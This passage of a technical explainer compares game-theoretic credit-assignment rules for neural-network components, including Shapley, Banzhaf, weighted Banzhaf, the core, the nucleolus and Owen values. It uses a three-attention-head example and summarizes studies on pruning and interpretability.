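The proof splits the game into smaller games, one for each set T. In the game for T, a coalition earns the dividend d(T) if it contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. These games add up to the original game, because a coalition's worth is the sum of the dividends of the sets it contains. In the game for T, players outside T are null players and get 0. The members of T are symmetric, so they get equal credit, which by efficiency is d(T)/|T| each. By additivity, each player's credit in the original game is the sum of these shares, which is the dividend formula.

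Shapley originally used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists as symmetry, linearity and a stronger form of efficiency. This stronger form requires the values of the players in a set T to sum to v(T) whenever the worth of every coalition depends only on its members in T. It also implies the null player axiom, because adding a null player to T doesn't change v(T), so that player's value must be zero.

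Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for the subgames of the game in question and the games built by adding and subtracting them. In a network, a subgame is what remains when some of the players stay ablated throughout. The small game for {U, P}, for instance, is the game with B permanently ablated, minus the games in which only U or only P can be active. Neyman's result largely answers the objection that the proof uses games that don't correspond to any network, but not completely, since the difference between two ablated networks is not itself a network.

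Additivity is the least intuitive of the axioms as a principle of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null player axiom with the single condition that a player's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is still the only value that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. A closely related condition, monotonicity, requires that a player's credit not fall when a game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. This requirement is sensible when comparing a network before and after fine-tuning.

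The three-head example shows how Young's condition works. Deleting the dividend of {U, B} doesn't change P's marginal contributions, so P's credit must be the same in the reduced game, which has only the dividends 1 for {U, P} and −1 for {U, P, B}. Deleting the dividend of {U, P} as well doesn't change B's marginal contributions, so B's credit in the reduced game is the same as in a game with only the −1 dividend, where symmetry and efficiency give each head −1/3. The reduced game has a total worth of 0, so U and P, which are symmetric in it, split the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each. P therefore gets 1/6 in the original game, B gets the same by symmetry, and U gets the remaining 2/3.

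### Efficiency and the baseline

Efficiency prevents the double counting that single removals produce. Two heads in series get ½ each instead of 1 each.

The total credit, however, depends on the experiment. When the empty coalition has a nonzero score, the credits add up to v(all players) − v(no players), which is how *QuadraSHAP* (2026) states the axiom. The second term is the network's score with every player ablated, so it depends on what replaces the ablated activations and on which components are players. In the IOI measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the total logit difference to divide would be larger with the 26 circuit heads as the only players than with all 144 heads as players. A statement such as "this head accounts for 20% of the behavior" therefore needs to specify the players and the ablation.

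The replacement can also change the shares while the total stays the same. Suppose U sends the same signal on every prompt, and we ablate it by inserting its average output. That average is the same as its normal output, so the ablation has no effect. P and B are each worth 1 alone, so the credits become 0 for U and ½ each for P and B. These add up to 1, as do 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so efficiency is no reason to prefer either set. A similar effect probably explains why the induction heads of GPT-2 small rank so low when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names.

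In that game U is also a null player, although the network depends on its output. Ghorbani and Zou's example of a null player is a neuron whose parameters are all zero, and the axiom is hard to dispute in that case. For a component with a constant output, "null" means only that this ablation cannot detect its contribution.

A credit near zero also does not show that a player is null. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit help by 1.44 when added to the circuit but hurt by 1.08 when added to a network with no working heads. In a two-player game between the circuit and these other heads, their Shapley value is only (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18 because the two large effects nearly cancel. The harmful effect comes from a network so damaged that its behavior may be of little interest.

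It therefore helps to report a range as well as the average. Aghilar and colleagues give each head's smallest and largest marginal contributions and its contribution to the empty coalition. In their ten-head IOI game, name mover 9.6 has a negative minimum, so it lowers the value of at least one coalition even though it raises the value of others. But a range cannot replace the average. In the three-head example, all three heads have a minimum of 0, a maximum of 1 and a contribution of 0 to the empty coalition, so the ranges do not distinguish U from the other two.

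### Symmetry when one head is dormant

The symmetry axiom gives P and B 1/6 each, even if P writes the answer and B writes nothing. These equal values work for deciding which heads to prune, but not for explaining how the network produced "Mary" on this prompt.

Even if real heads are never exactly symmetric, the symmetry axiom still matters in practice. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of worths, so heads that are almost interchangeable get almost the same credit. Suppose B replaces only 90% of P's effect when it takes over, so that {U, B} is worth 0.9. The credits become 0.65 for U, 0.20 for P and 0.15 for B. B now has three quarters of P's credit, though it still writes nothing in the intact network.

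Young's condition sharpens the conflict. It requires a player's credit to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, so the fact that P is active and B is dormant cannot affect the credit either receives.

### Adding up prompts and metrics

Additivity is very useful in practice, though it may be weak as a principle of fairness. A head's Shapley value for the average logit difference over 1,000 prompts equals the average of its Shapley values on the individual prompts, so researchers can compute values prompt by prompt and combine them in any grouping. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of several hospitals that use the same model but may not share their test data. Each hospital can compute every neuron's Shapley value on its own patients and report only those values, which can be added to get the neuron's correct total across hospitals.

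The same holds across outputs. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, so a head's credit for the difference is its credit for the first logit minus its credit for the second. For the same reason, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* can assign a generator's filters credit for whole images. It applies the Shapley formula to each pixel separately and calls the resulting map of credits a Shapley mode.

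Averaging Shapley values over prompts hides differences between prompts. A head that adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half gets an average of 0, the same as a head that has no effect on any prompt, so the per-prompt values are worth keeping.

Additivity also doesn't extend to nonlinear changes of scale. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Their effects on the logit difference are independent. If we convert the logit difference into the probability of the right name over the wrong one, that probability is 50% with neither head, 88% with either head alone and 98% with both. The first head adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only 10, so the pair looks redundant. We cannot convert credits for logits into credits for probabilities, so we have to choose the scale before computing the credits.

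### When noising and denoising agree

Noising and denoising can give a single head very different scores, but the Shapley value is the same in both directions if both use one table of worths. Define the damage from removing a set S as

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

Switching heads off in some order takes the network through the same coalitions as switching them on in the reverse order, and each head causes a change of the same size. For example, removing B, then P, then U lowers v by 0, 1 and 0, and adding them back in the order U, P, B raises v by 0, 1 and 0. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it gives each head the same credit under v and v*.

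Denoising and noising experiments do not always use the same table, though. Suppose P writes the answer, B is dormant, and the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. In denoising, a set of heads is worth 1 if it contains P and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values of U, P and B are 0, 1 and 0. In noising, with the remaining heads free to recompute, patching any set that contains U, or both P and B, does 1 unit of damage. This is v* for the original three-head game, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

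The tables differ because P's clean output, once inserted, keeps the effect of U's signal even where U itself is corrupted.

The problem does not arise when no player feeds into another. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, for example, the players are a head's query, key and value channels, which enter the head side by side. With three players, the Shapley value gives weight ⅓ to a channel's contribution when neither of the others is clean, ⅓ to its contribution when both are, and ⅙ to each of its two contributions when only one is. The method measures every coalition, so the values are exact. It then uses them to weight each channel's connections to earlier components.

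### Cutting a head into pieces

The axioms take the list of players as given, but a researcher has to choose it. Suppose we look inside P and find two neurons, P1 and P2, and that P can write the answer only if both are present. Nothing in the network has changed. A coalition is now worth 1 if it contains U and either B or both neurons. Three dividends are nonzero: 1 for {U, B}, 1 for {U, P1, P2}, and −1 for all four players. The credits are

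φ(U) = ½ + ⅓ − ¼ = 7/12,

φ(B) = ½ − ¼ = 1/4,

φ(P1) = φ(P2) = ⅓ − ¼ = 1/12.

B's credit has risen from 1/6 to 1/4 because we described a different head in more detail. In a random order, both neurons take longer to arrive than one undivided head would, so B is more often the first to complete a working circuit. If either neuron were enough on its own, B's credit would fall instead.

| How P is cut | U | P in total | B |
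|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Two neurons, both necessary | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Two neurons, either one sufficient | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 64 pieces, all necessary | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.485 |

In the last row, the head that writes the answer gets almost no credit, and its dormant backup gets nearly half. P and B are no longer symmetric once P is split into pieces, so the symmetry axiom no longer requires them to get equal credit. One remedy is the Owen value, which divides credit among groups before dividing it within them.

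The problem is worse for learned features, since the model has no natural units for them. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how much the choice of units matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position and measured the model's behavior with 384 random subsets of them present. They then fitted an additive model, which sums the features' individual effects, and measured how much of the variation in behavior it failed to explain on held-out subsets. They repeated this with random rotations of the 16 features, which cover the same part of the activation and have the same sum but divide it differently. The learned features' effects were closer to additive than those of the rotated features in all 18 combinations of three language models and six behaviors. For subject-verb agreement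 in Mistral-7B, the additive model typically failed to explain 2% of the variation with the learned features and 12% with the rotated ones.

When effects add up, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so its Shapley value equals its effect in a single ablation. The choice of rule may therefore matter little for many of these features. The 16 features are all at the same place in the network, so none of them feeds another. Heads spread over many layers are a harder case because they can feed one another.

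### Credits for filters, heads and experts

Neuron Shapley established the approach for large networks in 2020. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by replacing its output with its average over validation images, and they measured the worth of a set of filters by the network's accuracy on random batches of images. They estimated the values by sampling orderings of the filters and used most of the samples on filters that might belong in the top 100. A small number of Inception-v3's filters received nearly all the credit, and removing the top 30 practically destroyed the network's accuracy. They also valued the 2,976 filters of a smaller network that classifies faces by gender and was less accurate for Black women. Zeroing the filters most responsible for this accuracy gap reduced it without much loss of overall accuracy.

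*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) uses Shapley values to compare tasks. Fekete and Bjerva trained a classifier on top of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with 144 heads each, to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs covering 67 English constructions. For each construction, the worth of a set of heads was the classifier's accuracy with the other heads set to zero. This gave each construction a list of 144 credits, one per head. They then grouped constructions with similar lists into ten clusters. Six clusters largely matched between the two models, and many corresponded to recognized grammatical topics, such as the rules for "himself" and "herself".

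Fekete and Bjerva checked the clusters by removing the ten heads with the most credit for one construction and testing the model on all the other constructions. In three of the six matching clusters, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions from the same cluster than on the rest. This supports the idea that the model uses shared machinery for some topics, but two features of the method limit what can be concluded from the individual credits. First, they acknowledge that replacing heads with zeros may itself damage the model. Second, to save time, they stopped removing heads in a given order once fewer than half were left. Their scores therefore describe heads in mostly intact models, whereas a true Shapley value gives as much weight to small coalitions as to large ones.

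*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applied the Shapley value at several scales, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. In small networks that recognize handwritten digits, it measured how training affects the spread of credit over 200 neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the most credit reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to about 50% without the penalty, so the networks trained without it relied on more neurons.

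The largest network was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each, which are alternative MLP blocks. A router picks two experts per layer for each token. The analysis sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts and took almost nine days on one GPU. One expert in an early layer stood out on every task. Removing it reduced average accuracy, initially 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference.

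Results on grade-school math problems were more mixed. Removing the 40 experts with the most credit for arithmetic reduced accuracy from about 65% to zero, while removing the 70 with the least reduced it by only 14%. Yet removing the lowest expert slightly improved accuracy, and removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average. Individual credits do not predict the effect of removing a group, and the paper acknowledges that they cannot reveal redundancy between units. The router in such models already forms a coalition of experts for every token, so *SHAPE* (2026) uses those coalitions to approximate Shapley values and decide which experts to prune.

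Removal tests like these confirm that the top components matter, but not that the Shapley value is the right way to rank them, since a different rule could put the same few components at the top. Small games can be studied more closely because researchers can measure every coalition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 heads in each of six models with the GPT-2 small architecture, which makes 16,384 subsets per model. The study replaced the outputs of each subset with outputs from another IOI prompt and recorded how often the model's answer followed that prompt. All six models solved the task at least 98.9% of the time, but changing the answer reliably took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in the other five models. The study did not compute Shapley values, but measurements of this kind would be enough to compute them exactly. The result also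 shows that credits found in one model may not apply to another that behaves the same way.

### Shapley values of a different game

The axioms guarantee properties of the credits only relative to v, so the credits are useful only if v measures the quantity of interest. Some recent work on heads uses the Shapley formula with a worth that has little to do with ablation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* calculates worth from the entropy of heads' attention patterns, roughly how varied they are, and prunes the heads with the lowest credit. It also keeps only the dividends of single heads and pairs. In the three-head example, dropping the triple's dividend of −1 would give U a credit of 1 and P and B ½ each. These credits add up to 2 instead of 1 because the dropped dividend corrected for redundancy.

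Other papers use SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values for the inputs of a prediction model. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), that model is a separate classifier that predicts from measurements of the heads whether a language model's answer is correct. A head can have a high SHAP value there because its activity helps predict errors, even if it did nothing to cause them. Such signals can still help identify heads worth testing. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a model would complete Java code correctly, then removed heads that the classifier had identified. Accuracy rose by up to 13.6% when they removed a few heads selectively and collapsed when they removed too many.

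Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP values with causal effects for sparse-autoencoder features. They trained two classifiers to distinguish positive from negative movie reviews using the features of one layer of GPT-2 small, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 itself and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP value had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect. The signed SHAP value had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect.

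Averaging SHAP values over sentences made them worse at predicting the direction of ablation effects. Among features active in a given sentence, SHAP values for that sentence correlated weakly and positively with the signed effects, at 0.14 for the simpler classifier, while values averaged over 2,000 sentences correlated at −0.31. The averages predicted the size of the effects at least as well as the single-sentence values did, and clearly better with the more complex classifier, at 0.37 against 0.08. SHAP agreed much better with two gradient-based methods than any of the three agreed with the measured effects. All three methods explained the same classifier, so their agreement is weak evidence about GPT-2. The Shapley values for the simpler classifier were exact, so sampling error did not cause their poor match with the measured effects.

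## Banzhaf, the core and other rules on the same game

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. This weighting comes from the efficiency axiom, not from anything about neural networks, and a researcher who does not need the credits to add up to v(N) can choose another. The simplest alternative weights every coalition equally, which gives the Banzhaf value:

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S of the other players.

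John Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf value in 1965 to measure voting power. He described the board of Nassau County, New York, where six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure, and the other three members could never change the outcome. Each of those three therefore had a Banzhaf value of zero, even though together they held five votes.

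In the three-head example, U raises the worth of three of the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. P and B each raise the worth of {U} only, so each gets 1/4. The three values add up to 5/4, although the whole circuit is worth 1.

The extra quarter comes from how the two values divide the dividends. The Shapley value gives each member of a set T a share of d(T)/|T|, while the Banzhaf value gives each member d(T)/2^(|T|−1). These shares are equal for sets of one or two players, but three players get only a quarter each under Banzhaf, so the dividend of −1 for {U, P, B} lowers the total by 3/4 instead of 1. The difference grows quickly with the size of the set. If a behavior needs ten heads at once, each head matters in only one of the 512 coalitions of the others, so its Banzhaf value is 1/512, compared with a Shapley value of 1/10.

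A Banzhaf value is therefore not a share of the behavior. Dividing the three values by their sum would give 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but these shares would not be additive. The sum differs from prompt to prompt, so averaging the shares over prompts may not give the shares for the average behavior.

### Merging instead of adding up

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists an alternative to efficiency called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, so that they are always present or absent together, the merged player's value must equal the sum of their separate values.

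Suppose again that P consists of two neurons and needs both to write the answer. Each neuron matters only if U and the other neuron are present and B is absent, which is true of one coalition in eight. The neurons' Banzhaf values add up to 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, the same as for the undivided head. The Shapley value also keeps P's total unchanged here, but not in general. If U and P were the only heads, each would get ½ under either rule. Splitting P into two necessary neurons would raise its total Shapley value to 2/3 and leave its total Banzhaf value at ½.

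The guarantee is narrower than it may sound, as the Banzhaf values for other ways of cutting P show.

| How P is cut | U | P in total | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two neurons, both necessary | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Two neurons, either one sufficient | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Three neurons, all necessary | 9/16 | 3/16 | 7/16 |
| 64 pieces, all necessary | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

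The Banzhaf value still depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Cutting P in two changes the credit of U and B. With three or more pieces, P's own total changes too, because 2-efficiency covers only one merger of two players at a time. With 64 pieces, P's total is almost zero, which is worse than the 0.015 it gets under the Shapley value.

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) combines a merging condition with three standard axioms to single out the Banzhaf value. *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (Nowak, 1997) replaces additivity with Young's condition that a player's credit depends only on its own marginal contributions. It also requires symmetry, Lehrer's merging condition, and the dummy player property, under which a player that adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount. Young's theorem for the Shapley value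 uses efficiency where Nowak's uses merging, so the two values have much in common. In particular, both give P and B equal credit when P writes the answer and B is dormant.

### Keeping each component with probability p

Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, describe semivalues, a family that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. A semivalue is a player's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of the others, where coalitions of the same size are equally likely. The Shapley value makes every size equally likely, while the Banzhaf value includes each of the other players independently with probability 1/2. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, so the Shapley value is the only one that is also efficient.

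The definition permits some strange rules. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives the example of a rule that uses the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even. The Null Player Out axiom excludes this rule by requiring that removing a null player leave every other player's credit unchanged. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy the axiom, so including dead neurons among the players does not change the other players' credit.

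A more useful variation replaces the fair coin with a biased one, so that each other component stays on with probability p. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the resulting value has a simple form in dividends:

β_p(i) = Σ p^(|T|−1) · d(T), summed over all sets T that contain i.

For the three heads, this gives 2p − p² for U and p − p² for each of P and B.

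| Probability p of keeping each other head | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the head alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 (single removal) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p (Shapley) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Single removals are thus the end of the scale where p approaches 1. P and B lose their credit there because when either is removed, the other is almost always present to compensate.

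The last row holds in every game. Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of β_p over all p from 0 to 1, with the same p for all players. If each player instead has its own unknown probability, averaging over all possible values of these probabilities gives the Banzhaf value.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

One can estimate these values without measuring any marginal contribution directly. The method is to ablate a random set of components, record the network's score, repeat many times, and fit a linear model that predicts the score from a constant plus one coefficient for each component left on. If each component stays on independently with probability p, the other components are on equally often whether or not component i is. The best-fitting coefficient for i is then the average score with i on minus the average score with i off, which is β_p(i).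 In the three-head example with p = ½, runs with P average ½ and runs without it average ¼, so P's coefficient is ¼. Faigle and Grabisch explain that the Shapley value also comes from a linear fit, but one that weights the coalitions unequally and requires the coefficients to add up to v(N).

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) apply this idea to large networks in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, calling the method COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR sets a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, records the score for a given image, and fits a linear model to between 50,000 and 200,000 such runs. For image classifiers, the score is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. They tested the linear model on new random ablations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, predicted and actual scores had an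 average correlation of 0.65 when 5% of the filters were ablated. Predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone had an average correlation of 0.34.

They also tested GPT-2 on short children's stories, with 64,512 weight vectors as the components. COAR was fitted to runs with 2.5% of these vectors ablated, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the results of new ablations of the same size. The correlation was 0.66 for Phi-2, a larger language model answering yes-or-no questions. The scores are also useful for editing models. Ablating eight filters chosen using the scores reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and preserved its overall accuracy.

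A linear model can predict most random ablations well and still miss how the components interact. In the three-head example, the best linear fit with p = ½ has a correlation of 0.86 with the true worths, although no head achieves anything alone and P and B are perfect substitutes.

COAR also differs from β_p in that it ablates the same number of components in every run, so adding a constant to all the scores and lowering the intercept to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose we always keep two of the three heads. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 with an intercept of 0 fit perfectly, and so do 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 with an intercept of −1. The data determine the ranking and the gaps between scores, but not whether a particular score is above zero. Ablating each component independently would remove this ambiguity.

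### How much of the network to leave on

If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is included with probability p = ½, about 95% of coalitions contain between 60 and 84 heads. The Banzhaf value therefore mostly measures a head's effect in a network with roughly half its heads missing, which may behave nothing like the original. The Shapley value has a related problem, since it puts half of its weight on coalitions with fewer than half of the heads.

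Shah and colleagues chose their ablation fractions with this in mind, checking how far accuracy fell and how well the ablated network's outputs still correlated with the original ones. Removing 15% of the components reduced accuracy substantially in the two ResNets but not in a vision transformer, so no single fraction suits every network. A gentler ablation can be applied to more components. When they halved the components' activations instead of setting them to zero, a small ResNet's outputs stayed close to the original even with 30% of its components affected.

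A high p keeps runs close to the intact network but gives little information about what happens when a whole group of substitutes fails. The IOI circuit, for example, has three name movers. When one is being valued, the other two are both missing in only one run in 400 with p = 0.95, compared with one in four with p = ½.

The best p depends on what the credits will be used for. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores with 5% of ResNet-50's filters ablated and another with 10%. The first set was better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the second was better for large ones. p should be close to 1 for predicting the effects of small edits and low for pruning most of a network.

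One could also weight coalitions by something other than size. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) generalizes the Banzhaf value by making a coalition's probability depend on a separate measure of its cohesion. For a network, that measure could be how normal the activations look when only the coalition is on, so that coalitions that leave the network badly disrupted count for less. The resulting credits are still not guaranteed to add up to v(N).

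### The core and the nucleolus

The core takes a different approach and sets limits on the credits instead of averaging marginal contributions. It contains every division of v(N) in which each coalition's members together get at least the coalition's worth:

Σ x(i) ≥ v(S), summed over the members of S, for every coalition S.

Economists call divisions in the core stable because no group of people could do better by leaving and working alone. In the three-head example, U and P must together get at least 1, which is the whole total, so B gets nothing. U and B must also together get at least 1, so P gets nothing, and the only division in the core gives U everything.

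The Shapley value gives U and P only 5/6 between them, so it is outside the core. A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) notes that the Shapley value of a convex game always lies in the core, while the Banzhaf value is not guaranteed to. The three-head game is not convex, because P's contribution drops from 1 to 0 when B is present.

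The core can contain many divisions or none. If every worth is 0 or 1 and the full network is worth 1, the core is empty unless some component is indispensable, so giving U a perfect backup would empty it. Suppression can also empty the core. In the earlier example, head M is worth 1 alone but 0.4 together with G. A division in the core must give M at least 1 and G at least 0, which is impossible with only 0.4 to divide.

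The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always gives exactly one division. Each coalition has a surplus, which is the credit its members get minus its worth. The nucleolus makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is not empty, so in the three-head example it also gives U all the credit. For M and G, it gives 0.7 and −0.3, the same as the Shapley value.

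Attention heads cannot leave a network, so stability must mean something else here. One reading is that a subcircuit should get at least as much credit as the amount of the behavior it reproduces on its own. Since the credits add up to v(N), no set of components can then get more credit than the network loses when that set is removed. A component's credit in the core therefore cannot exceed the effect of removing it alone, and a head with a perfect backup gets no credit.

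In the two-player games between one head and everything else, an allocation in the core must give the head at least its denoising score and at most its noising score. For S-inhibition head 8.6 of GPT-2 small, any value from −0.021 to 1.214 works. Name mover 9.9 would need at least 2.575 and at most 0.294, so the core is empty. In these games, an empty core is another sign of a negative interaction.

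The core is a poor guide to pruning when components have backups. It gives P and B zero credit each, but removing both destroys the behavior. A set's total credit in the core is only a lower bound on the damage from removing that set.

### Pruning with different rules

In *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) compared the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and β_p as ways of choosing which neurons to keep. To set p, they removed random neurons and looked for the point where the network's output varied most, reasoning that this was roughly the smallest size at which the network still works. For LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, this gave p = 0.225.

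The best rule depended on the pruning procedure. When LeNet5's neurons were ranked once and only the top ones were kept, β_p did best, the Shapley value came next and the plain Banzhaf value did poorly. When a few neurons were removed at a time and the values were recomputed after each step, β_p did clearly worse than the other two. This fits the findings on ablation fractions. Coalitions with about a fifth of the neurons resemble the final network, but they give little information about the effect of the next small cut to a nearly complete network.

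With 22.5% of the network left, ranking the neurons once gave 59% accuracy, while pruning repeatedly and recomputing the ranking gave 87%. Starting from an empty network and adding the best neurons in steps gave 92%. The Shapley value beat the Banzhaf value on two text classification tasks, so the experiments do not favor one rule overall.

All the game-theoretic rules beat simpler methods on LeNet5, but on AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, removing the smallest weights worked slightly better. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that their estimates were too inaccurate for a game with so many players. They suggest trying the core and the nucleolus, which they did not test.

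In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether any list of individual credits is enough for pruning. They studied the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history. Working on three layers at a time, they set random subsets of heads to zero, with every subset equally likely, and recorded the accuracy. They then compared a linear fit, which approximates the Banzhaf value in this setting, with a model that also includes interactions between heads. Pruning with the interaction model gave higher accuracy in the early, middle and final layers, and also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

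## Values for components that come in groups

Network components come in groups, which the rules covered so far ignore. Heads belong to layers, neurons belong to larger blocks, and researchers often sort heads by role. In 1977 Guillermo Owen published a version of the Shapley value that takes such groups into account. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines the Owen value as the average of a player's marginal contributions over only those orders in which the members of each group join one after another.

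P and B both write the answer, so suppose they form one group and U forms another. The Owen value leaves out the two of the six orders in which U joins between P and B. In the remaining four, U gets the credit twice, and P and B get it once each. The Owen value is therefore 1/2 for U and 1/4 each for P and B, while the Shapley value is 2/3 for U and 1/6 each for P and B.

Grouping the writers makes U's credit independent of how many of them there are. With k interchangeable writers and no groups, U gets k/(k + 1), because it misses the credit only when it joins first, so ten writers share 1/11. If the writers are grouped, U and the group each get 1/2. Grouping suits the question of how much each stage of the circuit contributes, since both stages have to work, but the writing stage's credit then doesn't show whether it has one head or ten.

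One can also compute the Owen value in two steps, as in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026). The first step finds, for each subset of a group's members, the Shapley value the group would get if its other members were absent. The second step uses these values as the worths in a new game among the members, where each member's Shapley value is its Owen value. The group {P, B} would get 1/2 with P alone, 1/2 with B alone and 1/2 with both, so P and B get 1/4 each. The members' credits always add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups.

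### Two kinds of symmetry

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, list the five axioms that single out the Owen value. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value, but two weaker axioms replace symmetry:

- **Symmetry between groups:** if two groups make the same marginal contribution to every collection of other groups, their members' credits add up to the same total.
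- **Symmetry within groups:** two members of one group that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition of the others get the same credit.

These axioms determine the values in the three-head example, which economists call a glove game. Two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, puts the two left gloves in one group. Neither group is worth anything without the other, so each gets 1/2, and the owners of the left gloves split their half equally.

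Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya also show that Young's condition can replace additivity and the null player axiom, just as it can for the Shapley value. But the ordinary symmetry axiom fails, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power*. Two players that contribute equally to every coalition can get different credits if they are in different groups.

Symmetry between groups is also debatable because it ignores group size. If a behavior needs both a single head and a group of 118 heads, the single head gets half the credit. Some rules instead weight each group by its number of members, which would give U, P and B 1/3 each.

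The Owen value has a simple form in dividends, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025) use in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*:

Ow(i) = Σ d(T) / (g(T) · k(T)), summed over all sets T that contain i.

Here g(T) is the number of groups with at least one member in T, and k(T) is the number of players in T that belong to i's group. The formula divides each set's dividend equally among the groups with members in that set, then divides each group's share equally among those members. P gets 1/2 from {U, P} and −1/4 from the full set, for a total of 1/4.

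### Splitting a head without changing the others' credit

Under the Shapley value, describing P as two neurons raised B's credit from 1/6 to 1/4. The Owen value prevents this if the two neurons form one group and U and B each form their own. The game between groups is then the original three-head game, so U keeps 2/3, B keeps 1/6, and the neurons get 1/12 each. If P is split into 64 pieces, B still gets 1/6 and each piece gets 1/384.

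*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) extends this to any reversible change in how one describes a group. In one example, a credit model takes a customer's income, the number of payments less than three months late, and the number more than three months late (long delays). For a particular customer, either the income or the long delays would push the prediction to almost 1, so each gets a Shapley value of about 1/2. The model could instead receive the same payment information as the total number of late payments and the number of long delays. Any one of the three features is then enough for a prediction of almost 1, so each gets about 1/3, and the combined share of the two payment features rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the two payment features form a group, their joint credit is 1/2 under both descriptions.

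This is useful for learned features, where the choice of units is partly arbitrary. If a group contains everything a layer writes at one position, the group's total credit does not depend on which sparse autoencoder splits it into features. This holds only if the features add up exactly to the original activation. Autoencoders usually leave a remainder, which would have to join the group as an extra player.

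*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) describes a Banzhaf version, the Banzhaf–Owen value. Splitting a group doesn't change the other groups' values, but it can change the total for the group that we split. If we split P into 64 pieces that are all necessary, U and B keep their Banzhaf values of 3/4 and 1/4, but P's total falls to almost zero.

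### Groups within groups

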